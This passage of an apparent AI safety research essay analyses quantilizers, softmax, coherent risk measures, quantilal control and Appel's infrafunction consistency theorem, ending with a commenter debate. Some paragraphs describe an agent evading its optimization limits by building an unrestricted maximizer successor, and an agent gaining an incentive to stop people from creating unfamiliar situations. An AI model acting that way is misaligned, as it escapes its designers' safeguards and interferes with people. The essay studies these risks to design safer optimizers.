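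Kupper and Schachermayer drop the shift axiom, somewhat strengthen the continuity and monotonicity conditions, and find that only certainty equivalents of expected utility remain. This fits de Finetti's earlier result that the entropic measures are the only certainty equivalents that satisfy the shift axiom.

### How strong an argument is this for convex measures?

The theorem implies that an optimizer's rule, if it is coherent, law-invariant and time-consistent, must either ignore the objective or maximize it fully. Every rule in between violates at least one of these conditions, and softmax violates only the scale axiom.

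However, time consistency also rules out an overall limit on optimization. Kupper and Schachermayer note that any risk measure of the kind they describe is additive over independent positions. A time-consistent optimizer can therefore have a fixed penalty per unit of KL divergence from ν, but a designer who wants to cap the total divergence has to accept some inconsistency.

The inconsistency also does no harm to a quantilizer that draws a whole plan at the start and carries it out. A quantilizer could even replan correctly if it adjusted q. In the left-or-right example, it should use q = 1 after going right, which preserves the coin toss. But the correct adjustment depends on plans that are no longer available. If one of the left plans had been rated 90, the top half would have consisted of the plans rated 100 and 90, and after going right the agent should always choose the plan rated 100.

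Cialenco's weakest version of consistency requires only that a position certain to be acceptable at the next stage be acceptable now. Expected shortfall fails even this. Suppose a rising market leads to equally likely payoffs of −1, 1, 5 and 5, and a falling market to −10, 10, 20 and 20. The worst half averages zero in both cases, so the position will be acceptable at the next stage. But the worst half of all eight payoffs is −10, −1, 1 and 5, which averages −1.25, so the position is not acceptable now.

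Other coherent measures satisfy the weaker requirement. For instance, a supervisor could accept a position if its average gain, counting losses as zero, is at least three times its average loss, counting gains as zero. If this holds in every market, it holds overall, and it still holds after any rescaling. The corresponding optimizer makes options above its own score three times as likely, relative to ν, as options below it. For four equally likely options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, its score is 2. So the case for softmax over every coherent rule depends on requiring the strongest form of consistency.

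### Nested measures

Another way to keep the scale axiom is to give up law invariance. A nested measure applies expected shortfall to the last stage, then to the results, and so on back to the start. In the bank's example, holding has a risk of 100 after a fall and −100 after a rise. The worst half of these is 100, so that is the nested risk of holding. Selling has a risk of 60, so the bank plans to sell and later carries out the plan.

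Nested measures are time-consistent by construction, and they are coherent because the measure at each stage is. But their values depend on when information arrives. If the bank learned at once which of the three outcomes of holding would occur, the nested measure would equal the ordinary expected shortfall, 50, instead of 100.

A nested optimizer quantilizes at every step and rates each action by the score the agent will go on to achieve. The agent no longer departs from its earlier plans, but the limit on its behavior weakens with each step because the caps on the density ratio multiply. With q = 0.1, each step can make an action ten times as likely as under ν, so ten steps can make a whole plan 10¹⁰ times as likely. If a plan consists of ten actions that each have probability 1/10 under ν, its probability under ν is one in ten billion, yet the agent follows it with certainty if each action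 is the top-rated one at its step.

In the next table, each of ten steps has its own rating, spread evenly between 0 and 1 under ν, and the objective is the sum of the ratings.

| Rule | Largest density ratio of a whole plan | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from ν | 1 | 5.0 |
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.794 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Quantilize whole plans, q = 0.1 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.1 | 10¹⁰ | 9.5 |

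To keep the overall ratio at 10, a stepwise quantilizer has to keep the top 79% at each step, so it barely selects at all. Quantilizing whole plans does better under the same cap, but its advantage also shrinks as the task gets longer. With 1,000 steps, it raises the average per step only from 0.5 to about 0.516. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

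Softmax's density ratios also multiply across steps. If a softmax optimizer with β = 1 chooses ten times between options worth 0 and 1, the best sequence is about 45 times as likely as under random choice.

### When compounding matters

Whether the multiplied ratio is dangerous depends on how hidden costs arise. If each step has its own cost and the costs add up, a cap of 10 on the ratio at each step keeps the expected total to at most ten times its level under ν. Suppose a single wrong action causes a disaster, and its probability under ν is one in 1,000 at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of disaster is about 1% under ν and at most about 10% for the stepwise quantilizer.

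Costs that come from combinations of actions have no such limit. Jessica Taylor's example is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, each with probability one half under ν. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Some sequence of trades would encode a dangerous AI system. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under ν, so a designer who assumed that costs add up would count this sequence as at most twice as costly as random trading. Quantilizing each trade for profit wouldn't select for this sequence, but the additive bound doesn't rule it out.

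Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control makes the additive assumption precise for finite Markov decision processes. In such a process, the agent is always in one of finitely many states, and its action determines the probabilities of the next state. The hidden penalty depends only on the current state. The designer assumes a limit on its expected discounted total under a reference policy, a rule that says how the agent would normally behave. The quantilal policy has the best guaranteed result, and it maximizes

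expected reward − η × (the largest visit ratio),

where the visit ratio says how many times more often the agent is in a given state than it would be under the reference policy, and η sets the weight of the penalty. This is the penalty on the largest density ratio that produced the quantilizer, with visits to states in place of choices of whole plans.

Suppose each day an agent takes either the usual route, with reward 0, or a shortcut, with reward 1, and the reference policy takes the shortcut on 10% of days. A cap of 5 on the visit ratio lets the agent take the shortcut on up to half of days, no matter how many days it runs. Ten shortcuts in a row are then almost ten million times as likely as under the reference policy, but if the total penalty is the sum of the daily penalties, this increase doesn't matter.

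A computer can find the method's policy efficiently. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) assumes that future rewards lose value at a constant rate and gives an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time, improving on an earlier approximate one. Under that assumption, the agent can also choose actions with the same probabilities every time it visits a state, without remembering how it got there.

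If the optimizer recomputes its policy midway, it may get a different answer, because the limit on penalties is defined relative to the starting point. The guarantee also depends on what each state records. If a state records only today's route, the guarantee misses harm from combinations of routes. Recording the whole history covers that harm, but the cap then applies to whole histories again and leaves little room for optimization over a long task.

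### Appel's dynamic consistency theorem

Appel's solution is to have the agent evaluate its options with an infrafunction, which scores a distribution by its worst case over a set of possible objectives. Proposition 1 applies to ordinary objectives but not to infrafunctions, so an agent with an infrafunction may strictly prefer to randomize. The remaining danger is that the agent will discard the infrafunction after learning something.

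To prevent this, Appel defines an update. Suppose the agent has observed a history h. Each possible objective g becomes

(probability of reaching h) × (value of g from here on) + (value of g from all the other histories).

The last term is a constant once the agent's behavior in the other histories is fixed. The updated infrafunction is the worst case over these new objectives. By the theorem, an agent that maximizes it after h does at least as well, by the original infrafunction, as it would by switching to any other infrafunction or ordinary objective. *Infrafunctions Proofs* shows this by observing that the updated value of a continuation is the original value of the complete policy, so improving one improves the other.

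The drawback is that the update depends on what the agent would have done in histories that did not occur. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms, and each room offers options A and B. Under one possible objective, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and under the other, these values are swapped.

| Choice in the other room | Best choice in this room | Guaranteed value | Guaranteed value if the agent tosses a coin here |
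|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Coin toss | Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | A | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If the agent would have chosen A in the other room, the first objective is already well served, so it should concentrate on the second. An agent that forgot about the other room would toss a coin and guarantee only half as much. Similarly, the quantilizer had to know the ratings of the left plans even after going right.

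This is demanding for an agent with a long history, because the agent has to keep track of what it would have done in every situation it might have met. Softmax avoids this because its KL penalty splits into a separate part for each branch, so the best continuation doesn't depend on the other branches. This independence is the sure-thing principle, and anyone who found that principle too restrictive for a quantilizer has to accept keeping track of hypothetical behavior.

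Recent work suggests that the bookkeeping can be compact, at least in small problems. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a proof of concept of a closely related update, in which the agent is unsure about its environment instead of its objective. Each hypothesis values a return f at

λE_μ[f] + b,

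where μ is a distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is an offset. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent moves their expected value into b. Everything it needs to know about those branches is then in one number per hypothesis, and it has to store only the hypotheses that can determine the worst case.

This agent had lower worst-case regret (the largest shortfall from the best policy) than standard reinforcement learning agents in an environment where it had no basis for assigning probabilities. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with money according to its forecast of the agent's choice. These problems were stateless, so actions didn't change the situation the agent faced next. The experiments show that such updates can run on a computer, but they don't test whether a mild optimizer stays mild through a long plan.

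### Is this the right kind of stability?

The commenter on Appel's post who raised the problem of establishing the error bound liked infrafunctions, but thought the theorem was about the wrong property. For Appel, stability means that an agent has no incentive to replace its infrafunction, whatever it observes. The commenter instead wanted an agent with some protection against Goodhart's law to almost never follow a plan that gets around that protection, such as building a second optimizer that doesn't randomize.

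The commenter argued that by this standard an ordinary quantilizer is already stable if the bound on average error under ν holds. If building another optimizer would lead to terrible results, then f greatly overestimates the value of plans that do so. The bound can then hold only if such plans are very rare under ν, so the quantilizer will rarely choose them. An agent that acts in stages can keep the same guarantee by drawing each action from the quantilizer's distribution over whole plans, conditional on its earlier actions. The remaining problem is making the bound hold, and the dynamic consistency theorem doesn't help with that.

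The commenter expected simple choices of ν to fail because they don't separate plans that build optimizers from plans that don't. Suppose 1% of ν consists of plans that build a maximizer, and these plans score highest under f. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then builds a maximizer 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 always does. If the true value of these plans is a million points below their f score, the average error under ν is at least 10,000 points.

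The commenter saw other advantages in infrafunctions. An agent that randomizes because it reasons about the worst case has the same reason to build successors that randomize. It can also work out during a task that a particular successor would be dangerous, without having evaluated every plan beforehand. But an infrafunction that penalizes unfamiliar situations gives the agent an incentive to stop people from creating them. The commenter thought this was probably unavoidable for infrafunctions that evaluate whole histories, though not for those that evaluate only the agent's own policy.

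Another reader replied that stability usually means an agent wouldn't want to change its way of reasoning, and that a quantilizer acts as if it believed the error bound. Both agreed that one can't simply assume the bound. The reader also wondered whether quantilizing at every step gives the same behavior as optimizing one infrafunction over the whole episode, and left the question open. In general it doesn't, since in the left-or-right example, stepwise quantilizing with q = 1/2 always returned the top plan, while an infrafunction that leads to quantilizing whole plans with the same q keeps the coin toss.

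The reader pictured ν as the behavior of people using a particular interface. People aren't quantilizers, so editing one's own quantilizer wouldn't appear in that distribution, but building a successor might. If ν made quantilizer and maximizer successors equally likely, the reader saw no reason for the agent to prefer the quantilizer. The maximizer usually scores higher on f alone, so the agent would tend to build it unless the designer made plans to build maximizers rarer in ν or penalized them in the objective.
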